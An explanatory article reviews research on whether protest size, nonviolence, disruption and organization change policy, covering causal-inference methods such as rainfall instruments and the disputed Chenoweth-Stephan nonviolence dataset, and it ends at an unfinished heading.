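# Which social movement tactics change policy: the evidence on protest size, nonviolence, disruption and organization

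## What does it mean for a movement to change policy?

A social movement is a sustained, collective effort by people outside government to change policy or society, partly through public action. Examples include the movements for women's suffrage, for civil rights in the United States and for environmental protection. Sociologists, political scientists and economists have tried to measure whether marches change votes, whether blockades put the public off, and whether a law would have passed without the movement. Their answers often conflict, partly because they use the same word for different things.

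*Social Movements, 1768-2004*, by the historical sociologist Charles Tilly (2004), defines a movement as combining a sustained campaign, a set of public performances (meetings, marches, vigils, petition drives, pamphlets) and displays of worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Tilly traced this combination to Western Europe and North America in the later eighteenth century. By his definition, a single riot is not a movement, nor is a large group of people who happen to agree. He also warned against treating a movement as one actor, because the groups within it constantly compete and realign. For example, people who block a road may not talk to people who lobby a minister for the same cause.

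Political movements do more than protest. In *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*, a review of the research, Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010) count lobbying, lawsuits and press conferences as movement activity when challengers who lack political power use them. They exclude business and professional lobbies such as the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members already have access, and public opinion, which can affect policy without any movement.

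A campaign is a series of linked actions by a movement towards one stated goal. For example, a two-year push to keep diesel trucks away from one town's schools is a campaign within the environmental movement.

### Tactics

Conventional tactics are lawful, routine ways of influencing officials, such as lobbying, petitions, electoral work, or writing to a councillor about exhaust fumes. A demonstration is a public gathering or march that supports a demand without seriously obstructing anyone, as when three hundred people walk to the town hall on a Saturday and go home. Disruptive tactics are nonviolent but cause losses or inconvenience. For example, protesters might sit down across the gate of a truck depot. In a violent protest, participants injure people or riot, for instance by throwing stones at the police.

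Damage to property alone doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. *When Are Social Protests Effective?* (Shuman, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2023) defines violent protest as direct harm to people or property, which puts someone who slashes the tyres of an empty truck in the same category as a stone-thrower. Other researchers draw the line elsewhere. The meaning of a finding about "violence" can therefore depend on the definition used, so it is safer to name property damage separately.

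Shuman and colleagues also use two terms common in the psychology of protest. "Normative" protest follows a society's norms for how to object, and "nonnormative" protest violates them. Their nonviolent, nonnormative category (sit-ins, strikes, roadblocks) is close to what "disruptive tactics" means here. The two don't match exactly, because a legal strike can still shut down a factory. Shuman and colleagues also concede that people judge the same act differently depending on who is protesting.

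### Outcomes

Suppose a freight depot stands beside a primary school in a town of 50,000 people. Parents want the town council to bar older diesel trucks from the surrounding streets when children arrive and leave. Of the council's nine members, three favour the rule, two oppose it and four are undecided, so the parents need two more votes. Researchers would look for the same six kinds of outcome here as in a national campaign.

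| Outcome | What researchers count | In the invented town |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | News stories, online searches | The local paper runs a dozen stories about the depot |
| Opinion | Survey answers | More residents favour the rule |
| Votes | Election results, turnout | A councillor who opposed the rule loses her seat |
| Officials' behaviour | Speeches, hearings, bills, votes in the chamber | The council schedules a hearing |
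| Enacted law | The text that passed | Five of the nine members vote for the rule |
| Implementation | Budgets, inspections, fines | An inspector turns trucks away at 8.30 a.m. |

The last three rows roughly follow the stages of policymaking. In agenda-setting, an issue gets official attention. In enactment, officials adopt a rule, and in implementation, they carry it out. Amenta and colleagues add a stage before the vote, in which officials decide what the bill contains. That stage matters a lot to the parents, because a rule that exempts every truck registered before this year would pass easily but have no effect.

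Public opinion also needs dividing, into support for a policy, the salience of the issue, and whether people like the protesters. *Key predictors for climate policy support and political mobilization* (2023) defines salience as the importance people give an issue relative to others, and pollsters often measure it by asking people to name the country's most important problem. Support and salience can change independently. If sixty percent of the town favoured the truck rule but four percent named air quality as the town's biggest problem, a councillor could vote against the rule at little risk.

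Success on one row doesn't carry over to the next, mainly because somebody else makes the decision each time. An editor decides whether the depot is news. Residents decide what they think of it and, separately, whether to vote on it. Councillors decide whether to hold a hearing, which takes up an evening, and whether to pass a rule, which may lose them the depot owner's goodwill. A manager then decides whether to send an inspector. The parents control none of these people. In *Winning Woman Suffrage One Step at a Time*, a study of American state legislatures, King, Cornwall and Dahlin (2005) argue that each legislative stage is also harder than the one before, because the rules are stricter and the stakes higher.

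Later outcomes can also happen without the earlier ones. The depot owner might reroute his trucks to end the parents' pressure on him, without a hearing, a vote or a shift in opinion. The council might pass the rule because a new member cares about asthma.

A movement can also miss its stated goal and still win something. The sociologist William Gamson asked whether a movement organization had mostly achieved its aims. Amenta and colleagues later asked what the movement's wider constituency gained that it would otherwise have lacked. If the parents demand a total ban on diesel and get a two-hour morning limit, they have failed by Gamson's test but made a real gain by Amenta's. A movement can also do worse than fail if its own actions cause a backlash, which is a shift of opinion, votes or policy against its goal.

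Just Stop Oil, a British group that began disrupting traffic, sports events and museums in 2022 to end new oil and gas licences, shows that publicity, public support and policy change don't always go together. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) found that the group received enormous press coverage. After a surge in that coverage, articles mentioning oil or gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August. In a small survey that July, which was not nationally representative, 83 percent of 250 people had heard of the group, but only 17 people could state its demand with reasonable accuracy. In a separate survey, 16 percent of the public viewed the group favourably. Concern about climate change hardly changed. Opinion turned against a ban on new licences in the summer of 2023, which the paper attributes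 mostly to the government's arguments about energy security, and later swung back. A Labour government then adopted the ban, which the party had already promised. Ministers in the previous Conservative government had cited the group to justify tougher laws against protest.

The protests very probably succeeded in drawing attention to the issue and making it more salient, but not in making the group popular. The group's demand became policy, but the researchers say it is impossible to know whether the parties would have taken different positions without the protests.

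### Four routes from action to policy

Officials pass laws, so anyone who claims that a protest tactic works is assuming that protest can influence officials' decisions. It can do so in at least four ways.

The most familiar way for a movement to change policy is to persuade the public. The parents hand out leaflets, a local doctor talks about asthma at a public meeting, and three hundred people march past the shops. Some residents who had never thought about the depot decide that they favour the rule, and councillors who want to keep their seats go along with them. For this to work, residents have to notice the campaign, hear what it wants, change their minds (or care more than they did), and care enough that councillors expect to lose votes over it.

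A demand that attracts supporters can also alienate the wider public. The Townsend Plan, an American pension movement of the 1930s, recruited elderly supporters by calling for pensions of $200 a month. As Amenta and colleagues recount, opponents used that figure to turn the public against the movement's bill, which offered much less. Parents who call for a town without trucks may similarly alienate shopkeepers who need deliveries.

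Signalling does not require any resident to change their mind. An undecided councillor may know that most residents would tick "yes" in a survey, but not how many would do anything about it. If she won her seat by 120 votes, it is useful for her to see 300 people protesting in the rain. This helps explain the displays Tilly describes, which include the presence of clergy and mothers with children as signs of worthiness, and braving bad weather as a sign of commitment. Conventional tactics can signal too, sometimes more precisely, since a letter with an address on it shows the councillor that the writer votes in her ward. A signal is informative mostly because of the effort behind it. Signing an online petition takes little effort, and 2,000 signatures might come from anywhere.

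The third route is to impose costs on the target until it gives way. Suppose parents block a depot gate by sitting across it. Each hour of delay costs the owner $5,000, and rerouting the trucks would cost him $40,000 a year. Once he expects more than eight hours of blockade a year, rerouting is cheaper, even if the rest of the town is furious with the parents.

But the owner has to believe that the parents can keep coming back and that they will stop if he gives in. Shuman and colleagues similarly argue that people who oppose a movement's goal mainly want the protests to end, and have little reason to concede unless they think the protesters would then stop. Instead of giving in, the owner can ask a court to clear the gate, or ask the council for a new rule against blocking roads. The forty at the gate may be a radical flank, the part of a movement whose tactics or demands are more extreme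 than those of its main body, while the parents' association goes on negotiating inside the town hall. Researchers have not settled whether a flank like this would help or hurt the association.

Movements can also pressure politicians through elections, without a blockade. Amenta and colleagues observe that politicians typically fear a movement that could get them voted out much more than one that threatens to occupy their offices.

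Finally, a campaign can build an organization that acts later. Suppose the council votes the rule down, five to four. Parents who only marched will probably drift off. But suppose they have built an association with four hundred members, a contact on every street and someone who reads the council's agendas. Two years later they canvass for a candidate who supports the rule, she wins, and it passes. The year after that, when a draft budget drops the inspector's salary, sixty members turn up at the hearing. Researchers call this organizational capacity, meaning a movement's durable ability to recruit, train, decide and act through its members, leaders and local groups. A large membership is not enough to create it. The Townsend Plan quickly gained almost a million members but, according to Amenta and colleagues, still could not present coherent testimony in Congress.

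A single event can work through every route at once. The Saturday march might win over a shopkeeper, alarm a councillor, hold up deliveries for an hour and collect fifty phone numbers. A researcher who knows only that a march took place in May and a new rule followed in October cannot tell which route mattered, and would find it even harder to show that the march caused the rule.

But the routes leave different evidence. If a movement works by persuasion, surveys should shift before officials do. Signalling can succeed while surveys stay flat, and imposing costs can succeed even as the protesters become less popular. Organization may have no visible effect for years, so a study that checks polls a week after a protest would miss it. A flat poll is therefore strong evidence against persuasion but very weak evidence against the other three routes, though it is often misread as evidence against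 protest in general.

### Why "do protests work?" has no single answer

Shuman and colleagues propose that any claim about effectiveness should specify the type of protest, the audience and the outcome. The audiences for the blockade at the depot gate include the owner, the undecided councillors, the drivers stuck behind it, and parents who already agree but won't risk arrest. In the same week, the blockade could push the owner to reroute, annoy the drivers and reduce turnout at the next meeting.

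The reviewers interpret the research to mean that peaceful, lawful protest is better at drawing in people who already sympathize, while disruption can do more to win support for policy change from people who resist it. This is a plausible hypothesis, but it is far from established. Theirs is a narrative review, so they weighed the studies by judgement and did not pool the results statistically, and most of the studies took place in Western democracies. Their "policy change" category also combines public support for a policy with its enactment. They caution that findings on one may not carry over to the other, and the table above shows why.

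Research on disruptive climate protest has the same problem. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* reviews studies in which such protest lowered support for the activists and others in which it raised concern or media attention. These results can all be true, because they measure different outcomes. For example, *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience* found that concern about climate change rose in Germany after protests, but that doesn't show what Germans thought of the protesters. Some of the disagreement is real, because studies also conflict on the same outcome, such as support for climate policies.

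The best-known number in the field comes from the claim that a movement wins once 3.5 percent of the population takes part. That claim concerns maximalist campaigns, which try to remove a government, expel an occupier or secede. In the invented town, 3.5 percent would be 1,750 people. It doesn't follow from the claim that 1,750 people could get two more votes for a rule about trucks, or that it would take that many.

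## How can researchers tell whether a protest caused a change?

The parents' march caused the truck rule if the council would not have passed it, or not so soon, without the march. Researchers can't observe what would have happened that October without a march, so they use a stand-in, such as a similar town without a march, the same town a month earlier, or people who never heard about the protest, though any of these can mislead.

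### Four obstacles

Protests tend to happen where support is already high or rising. Imagine 100 towns with truck depots. In 40 of them residents worry about the air, and half of those towns adopt a truck rule whether or not anyone marches. In the other 60 hardly anyone worries, and one town in ten adopts a rule, again regardless of marches. Parents march in 30 of the worried towns and 10 of the others. Of the 40 towns with marches, 16 adopt a rule, or 40 percent. Of the 60 towns without, 10 do, or 17 percent. The marches have no effect in this example, but the towns with marches adopt rules more than twice as often because more of them were already worried about the air.

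Statisticians call the worry a confounder, because it affects both the marching and the rule. Researchers could remove the misleading link between the two by comparing worried towns only with each other, but they often have no good measure of worry. In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) studied the 2009 rallies of the Tea Party, a conservative American movement against taxes and government spending. They name this as their main difficulty, because local beliefs or a local habit of activism probably affect both the size of a rally and how people later vote.

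Some protests also follow a shocking event that would have moved opinion anyway. If a truck hits a child, 300 people march a few days later, and the council acts two weeks after that, the councillors may have responded to the crash, the march or both. The same problem arises with the 2020 protests in the United States, which began after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, a Black man, and a video of the killing spread. Many people who never saw a protest saw the video, which could have changed their opinions on its own.

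Researchers can also overestimate how well a tactic works by studying only famous campaigns. Historians write about the campaigns that won, and a researcher who picks cases from memory will pick from those. If 100 towns had truck campaigns and only the five winners made the national news, a study of well-known truck campaigns would find that they always succeed.

Publication adds a similar bias, because journals and researchers both prefer studies that find an effect. A reader's comment under *Piranhas in the rain*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, quotes an example from research on "nudges", small changes in how an organization presents a choice. In trials published in academic journals, nudges raised take-up of what they promoted by 8.7 percentage points on average. In 126 trials by two large American nudge units, covering over 23 million people, the average was 1.4 points.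 The researchers who compared them attribute a large share of the gap to publication bias, which small samples made worse. These figures don't carry over to protest, but they show how much publication bias can inflate a published average.

One remedy is to start from a full list of protests, which is roughly what Gethin and Pons (2024) did in *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*. An earlier version of their paper, *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, describes a database of nearly all protests held in the country, from which they identified 14 movements between 2017 and 2022, including obscure ones. Apart from the protests over George Floyd's death, they found minimal effects on anything except internet activity.

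The last obstacle works in the opposite direction, by hiding real effects. If a march in one city appears on every evening news programme, people in cities without marches see it too. Comparing cities with and without marches will then miss any change the broadcast caused in both.

### Event studies, difference-in-differences and survey experiments

In an event study, researchers track an outcome over time and look for a jump at the moment of the protest. If support for the truck rule averages 52 percent in the ten days before the march and 57 percent in the ten days after, the 52 percent is their estimate of what support would have been without the march. The method works well for abrupt changes in outcomes that pollsters measure daily, and it can detect effects that spread through national news. It can't separate the effect of the march from that of the crash four days earlier unless enough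 people answered surveys on the days between. It is also poor at detecting effects that take years, because many other things will have changed by then.

Difference-in-differences adds a comparison group that had no protest. In an invented example, a party's vote share rises from 48 to 53 percent in counties with protests and from 45 to 48 percent in counties without them.

| | Before | After | Change |
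|---|---|---|---|
| Counties with protests | 48% | 53% | +5 points |
| Counties without | 45% | 48% | +3 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | 2 points |

The researcher attributes two points to the protests. The starting gap of three points doesn't affect this estimate, because the method compares only changes. Neither does anything that moved all counties equally, such as a recession or a shocking video. But the researcher has to assume that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the protests, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. It fails if the protest counties were already moving faster, or if the video affected people there more strongly and that is why they protested. The assumption is more plausible if a chart of earlier elections shows that the two groups moved in step for ten years.

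The method also measures only the extra effect of having a protest nearby. Suppose television pictures of the protests produced two of the three points gained in the quiet counties. The protests then moved the counties where they took place by four points in total, but the researcher would still report only two.

Event studies and difference-in-differences tend to fail in different situations, which is a good reason to use both. Gethin and Pons combined national event studies with comparisons between places that had more and less protest, so the small effects they found are harder to dismiss. A shocking event that favours the movement should inflate the national estimate. If that estimate is still near zero, the event is unlikely to be hiding a large effect of the protest, because it could do so only by pushing opinion against the movement.

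Survey experiments remove confounding by choosing at random who reads about a protest. A researcher might recruit 2,000 people and randomly assign half to read a news story about parents blocking the depot gate and half to read one about a street market. If 46 percent of the first group and 41 percent of the second support the truck rule, the protest story probably caused the gap. The evidence would be only just convincing, because the margin of error on the gap is about four points with groups this size. The researcher can also vary one detail of the story at a time, such as whether the protesters damaged a truck.

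Survey experiments can't easily show how much the effects they measure matter outside the survey. Participants read the whole story because the researcher asked them to, while in town they might have skipped it or heard the owner's reply an hour later. Most of these experiments record answers minutes after the reading, not votes the following year. They also mainly test persuasion rather than the other routes from protest to policy.

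### The rainfall method, step by step

Researchers cannot randomly assign some towns to hold protests and others not to, but they can sometimes use a natural experiment, a study that relies on chance variation in the world instead. The best-known source of this variation in protest research is rain.

The numbers in this example are invented. A movement holds rallies on the same Saturday in 400 counties of 100,000 people each, and it rains in 100 of those counties. The movement favours one party, and an election follows a year later.

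| | 300 dry counties | 100 rainy counties | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attendance at the rally | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Average votes for the party | 21,000 | 20,400 | 600 |

The researcher finds that rain kept an average of 200 people per rainy county at home, and that the party won 600 fewer votes in the average rainy county than in the average dry one. If the missing protesters are the only reason for the missing votes, each protester was worth 600 ÷ 200 = 3 votes. This is plausible because someone who attends a rally may go on to recruit neighbours or canvass.

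Comparing counties with large and small rallies would mix the effect of a rally with the movement's existing popularity, because large rallies happen where the movement is already popular. Rain is no more likely in those places, at least once researchers account for climate. Seattle is wetter than Phoenix and also votes differently, so researchers should compare counties that had about the same chance of rain that day, some of which got rain and some of which didn't. Madestam and colleagues did this by sorting counties into ten groups according to how often it had rained there on April days since 1980.

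In this design, rain is an instrumental variable: something that changes the suspected cause (attendance) but is assumed to affect the outcome (votes) in no other way. The assumption has a name, the exclusion restriction, and the division is meaningless without it. Suppose that rain also kept newspaper reporters away, and that the lost coverage cost the party 200 votes per county by itself. Then the missing protesters account for only 400 of the 600 votes, and the true figure is two votes per protester. In general:

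estimate = true effect + (votes that rain removes by other routes ÷ protesters whom rain keeps at home)

If rain affects votes other than by reducing attendance, the method divides that error by the number of people the rain kept at home. In this example, an error of 200 votes divided by 200 absent people adds one vote per protester to the estimate. If the rain had kept only 50 people at home, the same error would have added four. The method is therefore most trustworthy when rain cuts attendance heavily. When rain deters almost nobody, even a small error can produce a large but meaningless estimate.

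Madestam and colleagues note that rain could affect the outcome in two ways other than by reducing attendance. It may make a rally less pleasant for those who do come, so that fewer of them form the ties that help a movement grow. It may also make reporters less likely to cover the event, whatever its size. The researchers therefore also present the gap between rainy and dry places (the 600 votes in the example) without dividing it by the difference in attendance. This requires only the weaker assumption that rain on the day affected the outcome through the rally, whether by shrinking the crowd, spoiling the mood or reducing press coverage.

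Even a sound estimate applies only to some protesters, so economists call it a local average treatment effect. Here it applies to the 200 people who march in sunshine and stay at home in the rain, not to the committed 300 who turn up anyway. If casual supporters have more friends outside the movement than committed ones do, their attendance may win over more people, and three votes per protester would overstate the average marcher's effect.

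### What else does rain change?

The broadest criticism of this method is *Rain, rain, go away*, in which the political scientist Jonathan Mellon reviewed 289 studies and collected 194 variables that researchers had already linked to the weather. Rain could affect the outcome through any of these variables, even if the protest had no effect. The criticism is hard to dismiss because the evidence comes from researchers who use the method themselves. One uses rain as an instrument for protest attendance, another for farm income, and a third for voter turnout. If rain does change all three, each study may be crediting its own variable with effects of the other two.

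Several economists studying civil war have used rain as an instrument for economic growth, since rain makes crops grow in farming countries. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog objects that heavy rain also cuts off whole districts and makes it difficult to assemble large groups, which may bias estimates of growth's effect. Researchers who use rain to study protest rely on its effect on assembly, so for them the effect on crops may bias the estimate.

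In a 2022 draft quoted in the economics blog post *It may be time to reconsider weather variables as instruments* (2022), Mellon uses a test from the economist Scott Cunningham. A good instrument should have a "certain ridiculousness", meaning that its link with the outcome should look absurd until someone explains the hidden step. Mellon thinks the links between weather and social life are far too ordinary to pass.

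The 194 variables are potential violations, and they are not all equally relevant to a protest study that uses one day's rain. A drought can ruin a region's farms and change its politics for years, but rain on a single day eighteen months before an election has fewer ways to affect the result. In comments reproduced in *Piranhas in the rain*, Gaurav Sood similarly finds studies of small, local fluctuations in weather less suspect than studies of long periods. But he also warns that the weather on one day resembles the weather in the surrounding weeks, so a county with a wet rally day has probably had a wet month too, and few studies adjust for that.

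Some of the published links may also be false. For example, rain might change votes by making people gloomy. But *the mysterious inefficacy of weather* (2015), a blog post by the psychologist Tal Yarkoni, describes a data search that found little sign that temperature, rain or humidity affects mood much. Yarkoni never published the project as a paper. A review that counts published links misses results like this one, so it will tend to overstate the number of real links.

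Publication bias can also inflate the results of the rainfall method. Sood points out that "rain" has no single definition. A researcher can measure inches or hours, at one weather station or several, and may settle on whichever version best predicts attendance. Madestam and colleagues counted a county as rainy if it got at least a tenth of an inch, then repeated the analysis with a threshold of 0.35 inches and with the exact amount of rain. Rainfall studies should include at least this kind of check.

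The most important criticism for protest studies is probably that a few things closely tied to the rally, especially news coverage and the experience of the people who came, may affect votes separately from the number of protesters. This makes "votes per protester" a doubtful measure, but it does less to weaken the broader claim that the rally as a whole had an effect.

### Rain falls on neighbours together

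The invented study has 400 counties, 100 of them wet, but the wet counties are not fully independent pieces of evidence because each storm covers many counties at once. Suppose that four storms each soaked 25 neighbouring counties, and that in the area under one storm a large factory had just closed and turned voters against the party. The party would do badly in all 25 counties, and a standard formula would count them as 25 separate pieces of evidence about rain. In the extreme case, where such outside influences affect every county under a storm equally, the researcher has four independent wet observations instead of 100, and her margin of error should be about five times as wide as the formula gives.

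*When do protests affect policy?* (2017), another post on Gelman's blog, applies this objection to the Tea Party study, which covered 2,758 counties. Because nearby counties tend to have similar weather, Gelman judges the study to be "more of an N=5 or N=10 thing than N=2758", though this is an informed guess rather than a calculation.

In *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015), a CESifo working paper, the economist Jo Thori Lind simulated data in which rain had no effect on the outcome, but both followed geographic trends. A standard test should wrongly report an effect in about 5 percent of such cases, but in the worst simulations it did so in up to 99 percent. Lind then used real data to estimate the effect on Norwegian voter turnout of rain on days when there was no election. The estimates were spread very differently from what statistical theory predicts for a variable that has no effect.

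Cooperman (2017), in *Randomization Inference with Rainfall Data*, re-examined an influential study of whether rain on election day lowers turnout in US presidential elections. She used 73 years of US rainfall patterns, instead of a formula, to estimate the margin of error. She drew patterns at random from election days and days that could have been election days, then calculated the effect each would have appeared to show if rain had no effect on turnout. Because each draw was a real day's rainfall map, it preserved the geographic pattern of the rain. The effect of rain on turnout proved more uncertain than the conventional formula had implied.

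Both papers study voter turnout, not protest, so they don't show that any particular protest finding is false. But the flaw comes from the geography of rain, which is the same whatever outcome a researcher studies.

### Placebo tests and sensitivity analysis

Cooperman's method is a kind of placebo test, which reruns an analysis on a date or outcome where no effect should exist to see whether it finds one anyway. Researchers who use rain mainly rely on such tests to address the problem of neighbouring counties. Madestam and colleagues replaced the rain on the rally day with the rain on 627 other April days between 1980 and 2008. Rain on these other days seemed to reduce the Republican vote as much as rain on the rally day about 4 percent of the time, or 9 percent counting equally large effects in either direction.

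The researchers also ran a placebo test on outcomes, checking whether the counties that were rainy in April 2009 had voted differently in 2008. The rain couldn't have affected that earlier election, so a difference would have shown that the rainy counties were already politically unusual. They found no significant difference.

Different placebo tests catch different problems. Rain from April 1985 clusters geographically much as rain on the day of the rallies did, so it tests whether clustered storms alone could have produced the result. It can't test whether rain in spring 2009 affected the 2010 vote through something other than the rallies, because rain from decades earlier would no longer have such an effect. For that, a researcher would need to look at rain on other days that spring, when nobody rallied. Neither test would detect an effect that depends on a rally taking place, such as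 rain keeping reporters away.

Sensitivity analysis is more useful for that kind of violation. The researcher asks how badly the exclusion restriction would have to fail before the conclusion changed. In the invented example, other routes would have to explain all 600 missing votes to reduce the estimated effect of protesters to zero. But if the margin of error on the gap runs from 100 to 1,100 votes, other routes would have to explain only 100 votes to make zero effect plausible. If previous research on newspapers suggests that lost coverage reduces the vote by about 20, the researcher can still rule out zero effect, but not if it suggests a reduction of 300.

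Mellon applied this kind of analysis to existing studies, using effect sizes that other researchers had reported. He found that many of the violations were large enough to overturn numerous published results. Published effects tend to be too large, so some of the violations may be smaller than they look. Still, researchers who use rain now need to show how large a violation would overturn their results.

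Researchers can also check a rainfall result with a method that doesn't use rain. *Weather to protest*, by Klein Teeselink and Melios, used both the rainfall method and difference-in-differences to study how the 2020 protests affected the presidential election. Agreement between the two methods is reassuring because reporters who stay away when it rains can't bias a comparison that ignores the weather. It is less reassuring if the same problem could bias both methods, for example if the storms happened to miss counties that were already moving towards one party.

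### A checklist for reading a study of protest

- What stands in for the world without the protest: an earlier date, another place, or a randomly chosen group?
- Was support already rising, or rising faster in the places that protested? Look for a chart that starts well before the event.
- What else happened that week? A killing, a crash or an election debate may explain the same jump.
- Could the comparison group have followed the protest on the news? If so, a small difference may hide a larger national effect.
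- How did the researchers choose their protests? A complete list is better than a selection of famous ones.
- If they used rain, how many people did it keep at home, and what else could it have changed?
- How many independent storms, cities or weeks lie behind the number of rows in the data?
- Which error could the placebo test have caught, and how large a leak would overturn the result?
- What did they measure, and how long afterwards?

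## Does nonviolence work better than violence?

The best-known evidence comes from campaigns to remove governments, where the alternative to nonviolence is usually armed rebellion. In a democracy, it is more often a riot that lasts a night or two. Researchers have mostly studied the two settings separately, and a finding from one may not hold in the other.

### A list of 323 campaigns

Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist, and Maria Stephan, then at the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, compiled a list of 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth 2008), they reported that major nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for violent ones.

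Nearly all of the campaigns had maximalist goals, while about ten had some other major goal. The researchers left out large social and economic movements, including the American civil rights movement, so a campaign for a truck rule would have been excluded regardless of its size.

Stephan and Chenoweth counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. They recorded a limited success if it won something substantial but less than its goal, such as local autonomy instead of independence. They recorded the rest as failures, including campaigns still under way in 2006, such as the West Papuan campaign against Indonesian rule that began in 1964. The "discernible effect" condition means that somebody had to judge whether a campaign caused the result before any statistical analysis began.

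The researchers labeled each campaign either nonviolent, meaning primarily or entirely nonviolent, or violent, meaning it committed a significant amount of violence. They acknowledge that this simplifies cases like the African National Congress in South Africa, which used both methods.

They also used different sources for the two kinds of campaign. They found the nonviolent ones in books and articles on nonviolent conflict, checked them against encyclopedias and case studies, and asked experts what was missing. They took the violent ones mainly from a database of civil wars, which includes a conflict only if it caused at least 1,000 battle deaths.

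Nonviolent resistance in this research includes not only marches but also boycotts, strikes and organized refusal to cooperate with the authorities. Chenoweth told PolicyCast, a Harvard Kennedy School podcast, that there is no evidence that nonviolent protests succeed on their own. People who cite the 53 percent figure in support of a march are therefore applying it to something the researchers didn't study.

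### Crowds, crackdowns and defections

In their book *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) argue that nonviolent campaigns attract more people because they are easier to join. Joining a guerrilla army usually takes physical fitness and a willingness to kill, while a shopkeeper can join a general strike by staying closed. In their account, a larger campaign can disrupt more of the economy and invent new tactics when the police block the old ones.

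Governments also find it harder to justify attacking unarmed people. When troops shoot at strikers, some of the government's supporters may stop obeying orders, and foreign governments may condemn it. Researchers call this backfire. Troops who face armed insurgents are more likely to stay loyal, partly because an officer who tries to change sides has to trust that the insurgents won't kill him.

The 2008 article tested parts of this argument. Among campaigns that governments met with violence, nonviolent ones were more than six times likelier to succeed fully than violent ones. Large-scale defections by the security forces also seem to help, more than quadrupling a campaign's chances. But nonviolence had no statistically significant effect on whether the security forces defected, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The measure of defections excluded civil servants, so it may have missed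 quieter shifts of loyalty.

### The fall in success rates

Nonviolent campaigns have since become less successful. According to a 2019 press article quoted on the blog New Savanna (2019), Chenoweth found that 70 percent of protests demanding systemic political change succeeded around the turn of the century, but only 30 percent did by the late 2010s. The decline began in the mid-2000s, near the end of the period the original dataset covers. These figures come from a journalist's summary, in which "protests" may not mean exactly the same thing as "campaigns" in the dataset.

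Chenoweth first attributed the decline in success to governments learning how to respond, in a paper summarized by the publication *Waging Nonviolence* (2017). In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth added that the movements themselves had changed in structure and become less capable. By then civil resistance had overtaken armed struggle as the most common method among revolutionary movements. This shift alone could lower the success rate if groups with little preparation or support now try a method that only stronger groups used to attempt.

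Nonviolence may still have an advantage despite the fall, because armed campaigns may have become less successful too. A Stockholm University press release, *Nonviolent Movements Not Only Win — They Win Faster* (2026), describes a recent study led by Ilker Kalin, which found that nonviolent movements still win more often and sooner. The fall does suggest that a campaign's chances depend heavily on when it takes place, so the 53 percent figure, an average over a century, is a poor forecast for a campaign that starts now.

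### Failures that nobody recorded

Researchers can easily overlook failed nonviolent campaigns. If the police arrest the organizers of a general strike in its first week, the strike may get only a few lines in a local newspaper, while an insurgency that fails after five years leaves thousands dead and appears in many histories. Stephan and Chenoweth described this bias towards success as the major limitation of their study.

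The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq later identified 13 South American campaigns that he thought belonged in the dataset. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those succeeded. Chenoweth accepted that the first version omitted some cases, but replied that Lehoucq may have used different criteria for inclusion. Another critic, Alexei Anisin, argued that the dataset also omits many successful violent revolutions, which would make violence look less effective than it is.

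Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, recounts this exchange and then asks how many failed campaigns would have to be missing from the data to undo the book's statistical results. Those results come mainly from eight regression models, which estimate the link between nonviolence and success after adjusting for different sets of factors, such as the country's population or how democratic its government was. When Dworschak re-ran the models, the coefficients matched the printed ones, but nonviolence was statistically significant in only five of the eight. The book's table had marked all eight as significant because, as a footnote explained, the asterisks in the other three came from a joint test of nonviolence and the number of participants.

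Dworschak then focused on the most comprehensive model in which nonviolence was still significant. It covers the 134 campaigns with complete data, of which 50 were nonviolent. In that model, nonviolence multiplies the odds of success by about 2.6, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 7.4, which includes 1, meaning no effect. Dworschak simulated extra failed nonviolent campaigns, based on real failures that the model had excluded for lack of data. Adding one was usually enough to make the result miss even the loosest conventional threshold for significance.

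This does less damage than it seems to, because the result was already close to the significance threshold and one more failure among 135 campaigns hardly changes the size of the estimate. Bringing the nonviolent success rate down from 53 percent to the violent rate of 26 percent would take more than 100 unrecorded failures for every 100 nonviolent campaigns on the list. Lehoucq found eight such failures on one continent. The list probably also lacks many small armed uprisings that governments crushed before they had caused 1,000 battle deaths, so the violent success rate may be too high as well.

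The model also adjusts for the number of participants. Nonviolence is supposed to work by attracting participants, so comparing only campaigns of equal size removes part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. Without that adjustment, Dworschak found a larger effect that could remain even if more failed campaigns were missing from the data, but an unmeasured confounder might still explain it.

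Dworschak concludes that the book doesn't provide robust statistical evidence that civil resistance beats violence. Crabtree and Holbein (2026) go further in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, arguing that the book misreported some results in ways that favoured nonviolence and that its main finding doesn't survive modest changes to the models. The book's web page now carries an erratum and corrected tables, updated in April 2026. Chenoweth and Stephan also replied in August, and Chenoweth's web page of publications, *Data Projects*, lists their working paper, *Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong*. The dispute is still open, but neither Dworschak nor Crabtree and Holbein claim that violence works better.

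### Riots inside nonviolent campaigns

Benjamin Case, and separately Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley, also object that campaigns labelled nonviolent often included unarmed violence, such as stone-throwing, arson and fights with the police. A campaign can count as primarily nonviolent and still include several nights of rioting. Kadivar and Ketchley also found that riots tended to accompany political liberalization in undemocratic countries, though this may be because riots are more common where a government is already losing control.

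If they are right about the labels, the dataset mostly compares unarmed movements with armed ones. It would still be good evidence against starting a guerrilla war, but it would provide little evidence on whether a mostly peaceful movement does better or worse when some of its supporters throw stones. Movements in democracies are more likely to face that second choice.

### Violence where the odds are worst

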